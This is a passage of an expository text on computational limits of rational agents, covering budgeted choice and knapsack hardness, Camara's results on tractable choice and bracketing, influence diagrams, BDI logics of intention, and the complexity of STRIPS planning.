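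The other exception depends on the shape of the network. One can group the variables into overlapping clusters and join the clusters into a tree, so that every variable shares a cluster with all its parents and the clusters containing any one variable are connected. The treewidth is the size of the largest cluster minus one, for the arrangement that makes this number smallest (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2012, *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams*). A program can start at the outermost clusters and work inwards, summarising each cluster in a table of the variables it shares with the next. Its running time is exponential only in the treewidth. If thirty doors stand in a row and the state of each depends only on the door before it, the clusters are the 29 pairs of neighbours and the treewidth is 1. The program then handles 29 × 4 = 116 combinations instead of about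 a billion.

### Choosing a bundle under a budget

Even an agent that knows exactly what each option yields may be unable to find the best one. The knapsack problem asks whether some selection from a list of items, each with a weight and a value, reaches a given total value without exceeding a weight limit. It is NP-complete. Replacing weights with prices and values with utilities turns it into a shopping problem, so choosing a bundle under a budget is at least as hard. Suppose a shopper has $10, can buy at most one of each item, and adds up the utilities of what she buys:

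| Item | Price | Utility | Utility per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | $6 | 13 | 2.17 |
| Stove | $5 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Lamp | $5 | 9 | 1.80 |
| Map | $3 | 5 | 1.67 |

If she starts with the item that has the highest utility per dollar, she buys the tent, can no longer afford the stove or the lamp, and adds the map for a total utility of 18. The best bundle is the stove and the lamp, with a utility of 19. She can find it by checking all sixteen bundles, but with sixty items there would be more than 10¹⁸.

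Knapsack is hard only when the numbers are long, which they rarely are in household budgets. For every whole-dollar budget up to $10, a program can record the best utility available from the first item, then from the first two, and so on, which takes about forty steps here. The number of steps is proportional to the budget, so, as with trial division, it grows exponentially with the number of digits.

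In *The complexity of the consumer problem*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) proved that a consumer's choice can be computationally hard even without long numbers. In their simplest version, each product has some features from a list, such as phone calls, email and music. The consumer gets utility 1 if her purchases together cover every feature and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether she can afford utility 1 is NP-complete, even if every product costs $1. They extended the result to the consumer of economics textbooks, whose utility function is continuous, never falls when she gets more of something, and meets a standard condition favouring balanced bundles. Their function adds up the quantities of the products that have each feature, then multiplies these sums together. Utility is 0 if any feature is missing and at least 1 otherwise.

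Their paper also gives the example of John, who spends slightly over $3 every morning on a latte and a newspaper and dislikes public transport. He knows that financing a small car would cost $99 a month but thinks he can't afford it. His friend Mary points out that he could if he gave up the latte and the newspaper, and he buys the car. Mary has told John no new facts, only pointed to a bundle he had not considered. Similarly, a good solution to a problem in NP may be hard to find but is easy to recognise. Gilboa and colleagues infer that households will copy one another's purchases and split their income into separate budgets for food, transport and so on to make the problem smaller.

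As with planning, the result depends on how the problem is described. It would not hold if the input listed the utility of every bundle, but Gilboa and colleagues think it is more plausible that people work out a bundle's utility from the features of the products.

Economists can also object that they observe only purchases, not the utility function behind them. In *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) proved that computational limits then make no observable difference, because if any utility function explains a consumer's purchases, so does one that is easy to maximise for every budget.

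### Tractable choices and bracketing

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, reached the opposite conclusion for choices under risk by considering an agent's choices from every possible menu, not just a finite record of its purchases. The agent makes *n* decisions at once, such as how much to invest in each of *n* assets, and each decision has a short list of lotteries. With two lotteries per decision, the menu's description grows in proportion to *n*, but the agent has 2ⁿ combinations to choose from.

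Camara's tractability axiom requires that a single program can compute the agent's choice from every menu in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. The axiom restricts how choices vary across menus, not the choice from any single menu. The agent must also satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so its choices maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function.

Suppose that P ≠ NP and that an agent's decisions are interchangeable, as sources of income are for an investor. Camara proved that a fast program can then maximise expected utility on every menu only if the agent's utility function is a sum of separate terms, *u*₁(*x*₁) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ). Such an agent chooses as if it made each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If an investor cares only about her total income, her utility function has this form only if she is risk-neutral,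 meaning that each extra dollar is worth the same to her. If she is risk-averse, no fast program can maximise her expected utility on every menu.

Camara shows what a person can overlook by bracketing, using the example of someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. For each kind of fruit, she chooses whether to receive a piece if a single coin toss lands heads or if it lands tails. If she chooses heads for the apple and tails for the pear, she is certain to get a fruit, but if she chooses heads for both, she gets nothing half the time. If she considers each fruit separately, she sees no difference between heads and tails, because either gives her that fruit with probability ½.

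Hedging of this kind can encode a logical problem. In MAX 2-SAT, which is NP-hard, the goal is to make each variable true or false so as to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a list, where each condition has two terms. A die with one side per condition picks a condition at random. For each variable, the person chooses between a "true" lottery, which yields a fruit if making the variable true satisfies the picked condition, and a "false" lottery, which yields a fruit if making it false does. She gets at least one fruit exactly when her choices satisfy the picked condition, so her expected utility is the share of conditions they satisfy. Camara constructed similar encodings for every utility function that treats the decisions as interchangeable but is not a sum of separate terms.

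*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) reports experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping. Between 40 and 43 per cent of subjects made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, or treating each choice separately, and at most 15 per cent made choices consistent with considering them all together. This fits Camara's prediction, though people may also bracket for other reasons, such as self-control.

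Some less narrow patterns are tractable even when decisions are not interchangeable. Someone choosing a city to live in can work out how much petrol, snow boots and every other product to buy in each city, considering each product separately, and then compare the cities. Camara calls the general method dynamic choice bracketing. To determine when it is tractable, he uses a graph with a node for each decision and a link between any two decisions whose effects on utility are not separable. The graph's Hadwiger number is the largest number of mutually linked nodes obtainable by deleting nodes and merging linked ones. If this number grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, a program can maximise expected utility in polynomially many steps. The program may need "advice", a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input.

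Camara also proved the converse, that tractable choices require such slow growth, but he assumed that no program solves 3-SAT in subexponential time even with advice. That assumption is false, because it is a stronger form of the exponential time hypothesis, which AI systems have since refuted, as Aaronson reported in 2026. If no polynomial-time program solves 3-SAT even with advice, an intermediate result in Camara's paper implies a weaker converse, that tractable choices still require the Hadwiger number to grow more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. The theorem about interchangeable decisions assumes only that P ≠ NP, so the refutation does not affect it.

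### When violating the axioms pays

Suppose an investor wants to maximise the expected square root of her total income, which is not a sum of separate terms. She can't do this exactly on every menu in reasonable time. She could choose tractably and still obey the axioms, but her choices would then maximise some other utility function. Camara shows how badly this can turn out.

In a numerical version of his construction, one of 100 tickets will win and the investor makes 98 decisions. In decision n, she chooses between $1 if ticket n wins and $1 if ticket 99 or 100 wins. If she brackets narrowly, she bets on tickets 99 and 100 every time, because that doubles her chance of a dollar. She then wins $98 with probability 0.02, so the expected square root of her winnings is 0.02 × √98 ≈ 0.20. Betting on a different ticket each time would have given her $1 with probability 0.98, for an expected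 square root of 0.98. With 10,000 tickets and 9,998 decisions, narrow bracketing would achieve only about 2 per cent of the expected square root she could have had.

Camara proved that, for every tractable agent that obeys the axioms, the share of the maximum that the agent can guarantee falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The result holds for this objective and many others, assuming that no polynomial-time program solves 3-SAT even with advice.

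A greedy rule does much better. The agent takes the decisions in order and picks whichever lottery is best given its earlier choices, as if all later decisions would yield nothing. In the example, the agent first bets on tickets 99 and 100, since 0.02 is more than 0.01. In the second decision, another dollar on those tickets would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.008, so the agent bets on ticket 2, which adds 0.01. It continues with a new ticket each time and reaches 0.99, the highest possible value. Camara proved that this rule achieves at least half the maximum if the objective never falls with more income and has diminishing returns. But the rule gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, which violates the continuity axiom.

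An agent can have this guarantee and still do at least as well as any given tractable rule that obeys the axioms. It computes both that rule's choice and the greedy choice, then takes whichever has the higher expected value by its own objective. This combined rule is also tractable. It is therefore hard to maintain that an agent with limited computation is irrational whenever its choices violate the axioms. Money pumps show that an agent that violates the axioms can end up with less than it could have kept for free, but on some menus a tractable agent that obeys them loses nearly everything it could have had.

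The objective itself can still be an ordinary utility function. Camara's theorem is compatible with the view that the axioms describe what the agent should aim for, but it counts against the further demand that the agent's actual choices fit some utility function exactly. In a later article, *Tractable Choice*, Camara concludes that economists need other definitions of rationality. He gives the example of a program that finds the best choice within a minute on 99 per cent of menus and settles for something worse on the rest. Such a program seems sensible, but the standard definition of rationality excludes it by requiring the best choice every time.

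### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram represents beliefs and decisions in one graph by adding two kinds of node to a Bayesian network. The agent chooses the values of decision nodes, and value nodes give a reward that depends on their parents. Arrows into a decision node come from the variables the agent knows when it decides. The courier's diagram might have a node for the state of door 7, a node for a sensor reading that depends on the door, a decision node for taking the corridor or the lift, with an arrow from the sensor reading, and a value node that rewards prompt delivery. A strategy gives an action for each decision and each combination of known values. Solving the diagram means finding the strategy with the highest expected total reward.

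Most solution methods assume that the agent remembers everything it has observed and done. The table for its last decision then needs a row for every combination of earlier observations and actions. With thirty yes-or-no values, that is more than a billion rows. Letting the agent forget some of these values shortens the table, but it can make the best strategy harder to find because the usual method of working backwards from the last decision may no longer apply.

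Mauá and colleagues showed that solving such diagrams is NP-hard even when the treewidth is two, no variable has more than three values and the agent observes nothing before it decides. They proved this by reduction from the partition problem, the task of deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, as 3, 5, 6 and 8 do (3 + 8 = 5 + 6). With such a small treewidth, a program can compute the expected reward of any given strategy in polynomial time, but choosing the best strategy is hard because even thirty two-way decisions allow more than a billion strategies.

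If the treewidth and the number of values per variable both stay below fixed limits, a program can get within any chosen percentage of the best expected reward in polynomial time. In *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011) proved that, under the usual complexity assumptions, no such approximation scheme exists without the limit on values. They also tested an exact algorithm on random diagrams with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies, and it outperformed a leading earlier method.

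## Belief, desire and intention in logic

An agent that compared all its options at every step would have to solve the hard problems of expected utility each time. People avoid most of this work by making a decision and keeping to it. In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that such decisions produce a separate attitude, the intention, which no combination of beliefs and desires can replace. Logicians and computer scientists turned his theory into formal logics of belief, desire and intention, known as BDI logics.

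### What intentions add

Suppose the courier robot has decided to take the corridor rather than the lift. Before the decision it may have desired both routes, because a desire only inclines an agent towards an action. An intention settles the question and controls what the agent does. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) explains that an agent with an intention works out how to achieve it and ignores options that conflict with it. The robot now plans which doors to use and no longer checks when the lift will be free. It saves deliberation by not reconsidering its choice without a reason. On Bratman's account, the robot drops the intention only after carrying it out, coming to believe it impossible, or abandoning a larger intention that it served.

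Some decision theorists object that beliefs and desires are enough, since an agent can recompute its best option whenever something changes. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, reply that recomputing takes time, during which the world may change again. Carrying out the first plan whatever happens is also risky. As a compromise, they have the agent store the result of its last deliberation, which they call the intention, and reconsider it only occasionally. This assumes that computation is slow relative to changes in the world. An agent that could recompute instantly would need intentions less, though Bratman also thought that agents need plans to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions.

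### Possible worlds

BDI logics represent beliefs without probabilities. Suppose the robot believes that the parcel is in A but has not checked whether door 7 is open or whether the light in C is on. Four possible worlds fit its beliefs, one for each combination of door and light, and the parcel is in A in all of them. The robot believes exactly the statements that are true in all four worlds, so it believes that the parcel is in A and that door 7 is either open or closed, but it has no belief about which. If it then sees that the door is open, two worlds remain. If someone has moved the parcel out of A, the robot's belief about the parcel is false and the real world is not among the four.

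An accessibility relation links each world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there. Conditions on this relation correspond to principles of belief. If every world is linked to at least one world, the agent's beliefs never contradict each other. If the agent would consider the same worlds possible in each world it now considers possible, it is always right about what it does and does not believe. Together, these conditions give the logic of belief called KD45. In the standard logic of knowledge, S5, the real world is always among those the agent considers possible, so whatever it knows is true. Goals and intentions have their own sets of worlds, and the agent has a goal if that goal is achieved in every goal world.

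### Persistent goals

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of belief, goals, time and action, although Bratman had argued against any such reduction. Each possible world in their model is a single course of events. The worlds compatible with the agent's goals are a subset of those compatible with its beliefs, so the agent chooses among the futures it thinks possible.

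The definition starts from what they call a persistent goal. As Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates it, an agent has a persistent goal that *p* when

- in every goal world, *p* is false now and true later;
- the agent believes that *p* is false now;
- before the agent gives up the goal that *p* be true later, it will believe either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

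In symbols, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and □ for "always", this is

GOAL(LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*p*) ∨ BEL(□¬*p*), ¬GOAL(LATER *p*)).

If the courier has the persistent goal that the parcel be in C, it keeps the goal until it believes that the parcel is there or can never get there. This requirement concerns what the agent will do, not its present state of mind, and Creel points out that an agent can therefore be mistaken about its own commitments.

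Cohen and Levesque's full theory also lets an agent drop a goal when some other specified condition holds. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who has forgotten his key and plans to climb the dormitory wall. When another student opens the door, he drops the plan, though he has neither climbed the wall nor found it impossible to climb.

An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that it was about to do it. An agent intends that *p* if it has a persistent goal of having brought *p* about through some course of action. Before acting, it must have believed that some course of action would bring about *p*, and it must not have ruled out the one it took. So if the robot reverses and accidentally knocks the parcel into room C, without having thought that possible, it has not done what it intended.

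### The dentist and the mountaineer

Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may expect it to hurt without intending the pain. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, all her goal worlds are worlds she believes possible, so each of them contains the pain as well as the filling. The pain is therefore one of her goals, but it need not be a persistent goal, which she would keep until she believed either that it had been achieved or that it never would be. If she learns before the appointment that a new anaesthetic will prevent the pain, she drops pain from her goals without believing that she has already felt it or that she never will. She therefore never intended the pain, because intention requires a persistent goal.

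Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this solution depends on the patient changing her mind. Suppose she never stops believing that fillings hurt. Pain then remains in all her goal worlds until she believes that her tooth has been filled, and at that point she also believes that the pain has occurred, so pain meets every condition for a persistent goal. Creel lists the inference from the filling to the pain as invalid even for a patient whose belief never changes. This is strictly correct, because the inference fails if she is already in pain or comes to think the filling impossible. But neither exception applies to an ordinary patient who arrives without pain and gets her filling, so Rao and Georgeff's objection stands.

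Munindar Singh found a different problem, which arises from Cohen and Levesque's assumption that agents eventually give up every goal. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal that *p*, is never wrong when it believes *p*, and does not come to believe that *p* is impossible before dropping the goal. The agent must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only after believing that *p* is true. Since it is never wrong about this, *p* must come true. In Singh's example, *p* is that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. If an agent had this persistent goal and met the other conditions, Kohl would eventually be on the summit, even if neither he nor the agent tried to get him there.

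Creel also describes Singh's objection that an agent cannot intend to repeat what it has just done, because it must believe that the object of a persistent goal is currently false. A farmer who has just planted alfalfa could not intend to plant it again next. Creel addresses this by including the expected outcome in the intention, so that the farmer intends to plant alfalfa for next season's harvest.

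### Branching time

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude with its own set of worlds. Each world is a tree with one past and many possible futures. The branches in a tree represent the agent's choices, and the different trees represent what the agent does not know. A statement about the future is optional if it is true on at least one path from the present, and inevitable if true on all of them. A robot in front of the corridor and the lift may believe delivering the parcel is optional without believing it is inevitable.

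Rao and Georgeff distinguish three conditions that can link beliefs and goals:

- Realism, which Cohen and Levesque assume: if the agent believes something, it also has it as a goal.
- Strong realism: if the agent has a goal, it believes that achieving it is an option.
- Weak realism: if the agent has a goal, it does not believe that failure is inevitable.

Under realism, someone who believes that the sun will rise has the sunrise as a goal. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic uses strong realism instead. For every belief world, there must be a goal world formed by removing branches from it, and for every goal world, an intention world formed the same way. The courier's belief worlds might contain branches for taking the corridor, taking the lift and staying put. Its goal worlds leave out staying put, and its intention worlds keep only the corridor.

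Allowing goal worlds that do not come from any belief world solves the dentist problem. In one such world the filling does not hurt, and a goal must be true in every goal world, so pain is not a goal even if the patient always believes it is inevitable. She can still use that belief to plan, for example by taking a painkiller with her. The solution is somewhat artificial because it gives her a goal world that she believes is impossible. It also covers only side effects that follow from her beliefs, so she still intends anything that follows from her intention by logic alone.

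### Commitment strategies

The conditions so far describe an agent's intentions at one moment. Rao and Georgeff add axioms about how long the agent keeps them:

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | The courier gives up when |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | it believes the parcel is in C |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success possible | it believes the parcel is in C, or finds every route blocked |
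| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | it believes the parcel is in C, or the recipient cancels the order |

With ◇ for "eventually" and U for "until", the axiom for blind commitment is

INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) → inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇*p*) U BEL(*p*)).

Under strong realism, an open-minded agent also gives up an intention when it finds that no course of action can succeed, because the agent can only have goals that it believes possible.

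The word "until" here allows an agent to keep an intention forever, so Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that it eventually drops every intention. A blindly committed agent will then inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. They acknowledge that this theorem is not very useful, because it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Another of their theorems does involve action, and it reasonably describes a robot in a world without surprises. A single-minded agent comes to believe that it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and, after each one, still believes that success is possible. If its beliefs are also true, it actually succeeds.

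Branching time also helps with a puzzle that Drew McDermott posed in 1982. A rescuer intends to save Little Nell from mortal danger. He is confident in his plan and concludes that she will be safe, so he drops the intention as unnecessary. If time has a single future, it is hard to say what is wrong with this reasoning. In a branching model, the rescuer believes that she will be safe on the paths where he carries out his plan, and that belief gives him no reason to abandon it.

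### From decision trees to possible worlds

In a decision tree, the agent chooses at decision nodes, the environment determines what happens at chance nodes, and each path ends in a payoff. Rao and Georgeff describe an algorithm that turns such a tree into possible worlds by removing the chance nodes and making a separate copy of the tree for each outcome.

Suppose the corridor takes 10 steps if door 7 is open, which has probability 0.9, and 70 steps if it is locked and the robot has to turn back. The lift always takes 40 steps. With a utility of 100 minus the number of steps, the algorithm produces two worlds:

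| World | Probability | Utility of corridor | Utility of lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 7 open | 0.9 | 90 | 60 |
| Door 7 locked | 0.1 | 30 | 60 |

The belief worlds carry the probabilities and the desire worlds carry the utilities. The intention worlds contain only the branch that the agent's decision rule selects. The corridor has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84, so an agent that maximises expected utility intends to take it. An agent that maximises its worst-case utility intends to take the lift, which never yields less than 60.

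BDI logic uses the same worlds without their probabilities, so the agent either believes a statement or does not. This is useful when nobody has good estimates of the probabilities. But the robot's beliefs are then the same whether the door is open with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and at 0.1 the corridor's expected utility is only 36. The robot therefore needs something outside the logic to make its decision, although the logic can represent that decision.

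### Logical omniscience

In a possible-worlds model, the agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. If *p* is true in all the agent's belief worlds and *q* follows from *p*, then *q* is true in all of them too. An agent that believes the rules of chess therefore has a correct belief, for every position, about whether either side can force a win. Goals and intentions also extend to all their logical consequences, because their definitions have the same form.

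Rao and Georgeff accept logical omniscience as a flaw in their 1991 logic and mention a weaker semantics that would partly remove it. Another approach is to give the agent an explicit list of the sentences it believes. *Formal Methods in DAI*, Singh, Rao and Georgeff's survey of logic in distributed artificial intelligence, says that this avoids omniscience but does not naturally support inferences among beliefs, desires and intentions. They think this is why the approach has attracted little attention.

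### The cost of reasoning about an agent

A designer who describes an agent in one of these logics may want to know what follows from the description. The basic computational problem is satisfiability, which is deciding whether a given formula is true at some world in some model. A conclusion follows from a description exactly when the description and the negation of the conclusion are not satisfiable together.

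| Logic | Complexity of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| One agent's knowledge (S5) | NP-complete |
| Several agents' knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents' knowledge, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |
| Belief, desire and intention with the temporal logic CTL | EXPTIME-complete |
| Belief, desire and intention with the temporal logic CTL* | At least doubly exponential time |
| Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic | Undecidable |

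Richard Ladner proved in 1977 that, with one agent, any satisfiable formula is true in some model with no more worlds than the formula has symbols. A program can quickly check that the formula is true in a model this small. With several agents, formulas can contain statements such as "the robot knows that the guard does not know that the robot knows the code". These can require exponentially many worlds, but a program can examine the model one branch at a time and reuse its memory. *A Guide to the Modal Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (Halpern and Moses, 1985) covers this case and common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on forever. A short formula about common knowledge can therefore constrain worlds any number of links away.

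Weakening the agent's reasoning can make satisfiability easier to decide. In *On the complexity of epistemic reasoning*, Vardi (1989) studied logics in which agents are not fully omniscient and found that satisfiability is always in NP or PSPACE. The agent's ability to combine separate items of knowledge, for example to know "*p* and *q*" because it knows *p* and knows *q*, raises the complexity from NP to PSPACE. One-agent S5 stays in NP despite this ability because the agent knows exactly what it does and does not know, which makes nested statements redundant.

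Most of the computational complexity of a BDI logic comes from its temporal part. Rao and Georgeff (1998), in *Decision procedures for BDI logics*, showed that deciding satisfiability in their BDI logics is no harder than in the underlying temporal logic. In CTL, every statement about a path must begin with "on some path" or "on every path", and satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete. CTL* also allows combinations such as "on some path, the door opens again and again and the light never goes on". Satisfiability in CTL* is complete for doubly exponential time, in which the number of steps can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. The 1991 logic is undecidable because it contains first-order logic.

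These figures measure the computation needed to reason about an agent, which can differ greatly from the computation needed to run it. A robot that follows ten fixed rules needs only a few steps of computation per action, yet working out what follows from a BDI description of it can take exponential time. Conversely, a short formula can describe an agent that no computer could implement, such as one that believes every consequence of first-order premises. Singh, Rao and Georgeff therefore separate the language an agent reasons in, which must allow fast inference, from the language its designer uses to specify and verify its behaviour, which must be expressive.

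A designer who already has a model of the robot can often check whether a formula is true in that model instead of testing whether the formula is satisfiable. For CTL, this takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model. However, the model can be exponentially larger than a succinct description of it. Generating a program automatically from a specification is a separate and often harder problem.

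### How often to reconsider

Bratman's claim that intentions reduce deliberation can be tested by experiment. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) simulated a robot in a changing, unpredictable world, with adjustable settings for both the robot and the world. They expected the best deliberation strategy to depend on the environment.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used a simplified Tileworld, in which holes appear and vanish on a grid and a robot scores points by reaching them in time. A bold robot finishes its current plan before making a new one, while a cautious robot reconsiders after every move. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the robot and how long planning took, and measured the share of available points each robot won.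 Bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious robots tended to do better, because they noticed when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

Suppose planning takes two steps, each move takes one, and the hole is ten moves away. The bold robot plans once and arrives after 12 steps. The cautious robot plans before each move and arrives after 10 × 3 = 30 steps, by which time the hole may be gone. But if the hole vanishes after the first move, the bold robot makes nine useless moves, while the cautious one changes course the next time it plans. Faster planning favours the cautious robot, and if planning took no time, it would lose nothing by reconsidering before every move.

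The experiment supports Bratman's view that it can be rational for an agent with limited computation to keep an intention without rechecking it. It does not give a general rule for when to reconsider, part of the wider problem of deciding when deliberation is worth the resources it uses. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* seeks principles for when an artificial agent ought to undo an earlier commitment.

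### Logics and working systems

Many system builders doubted that BDI logics had much practical relevance, because the logics lacked complete sets of axioms and efficient algorithms. Rao and Georgeff addressed part of this objection in 1998 with axioms and decision procedures, but an exponential-time procedure is still too slow for a robot that has to act in real time.

Rao and Georgeff had already conceded that a theorem prover could not run such an agent, because it might take unlimited time to reach a conclusion. They described an ideal program that repeatedly reads new events, generates options, selects some as intentions and acts, then drops any goals it has achieved or finds impossible. Taken literally, this program is not computable either, since it must work out everything that follows from its beliefs.

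The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) and its successor dMARS therefore use a simplified version. Their beliefs are plain facts about the current state, with no "or" or "if". Programmers write the plans in advance, each with a triggering event, a condition for using it and a list of steps. An intention is a stack of partly completed plans. These agents are far from logically omniscient because they draw very few inferences.

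Rao and Georgeff's main evidence that the approach works is OASIS, an air traffic management system that was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. The agent that scheduled the landings was single-minded, meaning that it kept its schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in order or that the next one could no longer arrive on time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still meet its slot, the agent did not recalculate the whole sequence, although a strict application of decision theory would have required it to. In an air combat simulation, replacing Fortran rules with plans cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day.

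These results are better evidence for Bratman's theory than for the logics. PRS dates from 1986, before Cohen and Levesque or Rao and Georgeff published their logics. The gain in the combat simulation came from a convenient way of writing plans. The logics are more useful for specifying what a system should do and for checking designs, which is how Rao and Georgeff proposed to use them alongside the simplified program.

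Meyer and colleagues report that Koen Hindriks and others found an almost perfect match between Cohen and Levesque's logic and GOAL, a language for programming agents. The main difference is that GOAL cannot express the persistence of intentions, which distinguishes an intention from an ordinary goal in that logic. Persistence is hard to program because its definition refers to an unlimited future. KARO, a later logic of action, avoids this problem by including the actions of committing and uncommitting. An agent cannot remove an action from its agenda while it knows that it can perform the action and thereby achieve one of its goals, a condition that depends only on the agent's current state.

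## Planning to reach a goal in a known, predictable world

A planner is a program that works out a plan from a description of the available actions, whereas systems such as PRS carry out plans that programmers wrote in advance. In classical planning, the simplest setting, the initial state is known and every action has a single predictable result.

### The STRIPS language

Most work on classical planning uses the language of STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. Nguyen (2026), in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan*, defines a STRIPS problem by four parts:

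- a finite set of facts, each of which is true or false at any moment;
- the initial state, which is the set of facts that are true at the start;
- a finite set of actions, where each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), a list of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a list of facts it deletes, del(*a*);
- the goal, which is a set of facts that must all be true at the end.

A state is the set of facts that are currently true. Action *a* is applicable in state *s* if *s* contains pre(*a*), and taking it leads to the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when it is taken, that leads to a state containing the goal.

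The courier task needs seven facts. Three give the robot's possible rooms, three give the parcel's, and one is true when the robot holds the parcel. The actions follow three patterns:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from X to a neighbouring room Y | robot in X | robot in Y | robot in X |
| Pick up in X | robot in X, parcel in X | robot holds parcel | parcel in X |
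| Put down in X | robot in X, robot holds parcel | parcel in X | robot holds parcel |

Filling in rooms A, B and C gives ten actions. The initial state is {robot in B, parcel in A} and the goal is {parcel in C}. Moving to A leads to {robot in A, parcel in A}, and picking up the parcel then leads to {robot in A, robot holds parcel}. The robot is never in two rooms at once because every move deletes its old position, though no rule forbids it.

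### Bylander's theorem

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Bylander's version of STRIPS also allows negative preconditions, which require a fact to be false.

Bylander's procedure shows that polynomial memory is enough to decide whether a plan exists. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, because removing the actions between the two visits would make it shorter, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. Storing the whole plan could still take exponential memory, so the procedure doesn't store it. To check whether the agent can get from state S to state T in at most *N* actions, it tries every state M as a midpoint and checks whether the agent can get from S to M in half the actions and from M to T in the other half. It handles each half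 the same way until only one action remains, and it reuses the memory from one half for the other. Since 2ⁿ can be halved only *n* times before it reaches 1, the procedure stores about *n* midpoints at a time, each taking *n* bits, or roughly 900 bits in total for 30 facts. But the procedure is slow. For 30 facts it may call itself some 2⁹³⁰ times, whereas an ordinary search would visit at most about a billion states but would have to store them.

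To show that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE, Bylander translated Turing machines with limited memory into planning problems. Such a machine reads and writes symbols on a tape with a fixed number of squares. The facts record the symbol on each square, the machine's internal state and the square it is reading. Suppose that in state *q* on square 4 the machine reads 0, writes 1, moves right and enters state *r*. Three actions reproduce this step:

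1. If the machine is in state *q* at square 4 and that square holds 0, add the fact "step (4, *q*, 0) under way" and delete "state *q* at square 4".
2. If that step is under way and square 4 holds 0, replace the 0 with 1.
3. If that step is under way and square 4 holds 1, add "state *r* at square 5" and delete "step (4, *q*, 0) under way".

The goal is a fact that an action can add only when the machine accepts its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. The number of facts and actions is polynomial in the number of squares. At every point only one action has any effect, so the planner never has a real choice. The problem is hard because the plan has to follow a computation that can run for exponentially many steps.

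Each of these actions has just two preconditions and two effects, so plan existence remains PSPACE-complete even when actions are limited to that size. It is still PSPACE-complete with two preconditions and one effect per action. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) proves that it also stays PSPACE-complete for a range of more expressive languages.

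Planning is NP-hard when each action has one precondition and one effect, but nobody knows whether this case is in NP. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) searched for problems of this kind whose shortest plans are as long as possible. The longest has 29 actions with five facts, where the number of states would allow 31, and 39 actions with six facts, where it would allow 63. They suspect that this maximum length grows only polynomially with the number of facts, which would put the problem in NP.

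### Plans of exponential length

The row of switches described earlier is a binary counter, and Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, write it in STRIPS with one action per bit. Action *aᵢ* turns on bit *i* and clears the lower ones. With three bits the only route from 000 to 111 is

000 → 001 → 010 → 011 → 100 → 101 → 110 → 111,

which takes the seven actions *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₁, *a*₃, *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₁. At a million actions a second, the billion or so actions for thirty bits would take about 18 minutes, but sixty bits would take some 36,500 years. Bäckström and Jonsson also describe a counter whose actions each change a single bit, so exponentially long plans do not depend on actions with many effects.

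This plan is long but regular. Let macro *M*₁ stand for *a*₁, and let each further macro *Mᵢ* stand for *Mᵢ*₋₁, then *aᵢ*, then *Mᵢ*₋₁ again. Thirty such definitions describe the billion-step plan. For one restricted class of problems, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists and, if one does, produce it as macros, even when the plan written out in full is exponentially long. Bäckström and Jonsson found it unlikely that every solvable problem has a plan with a compact description, at least if a program must be able to read the actions off the description quickly.

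### Restrictions that make planning easier

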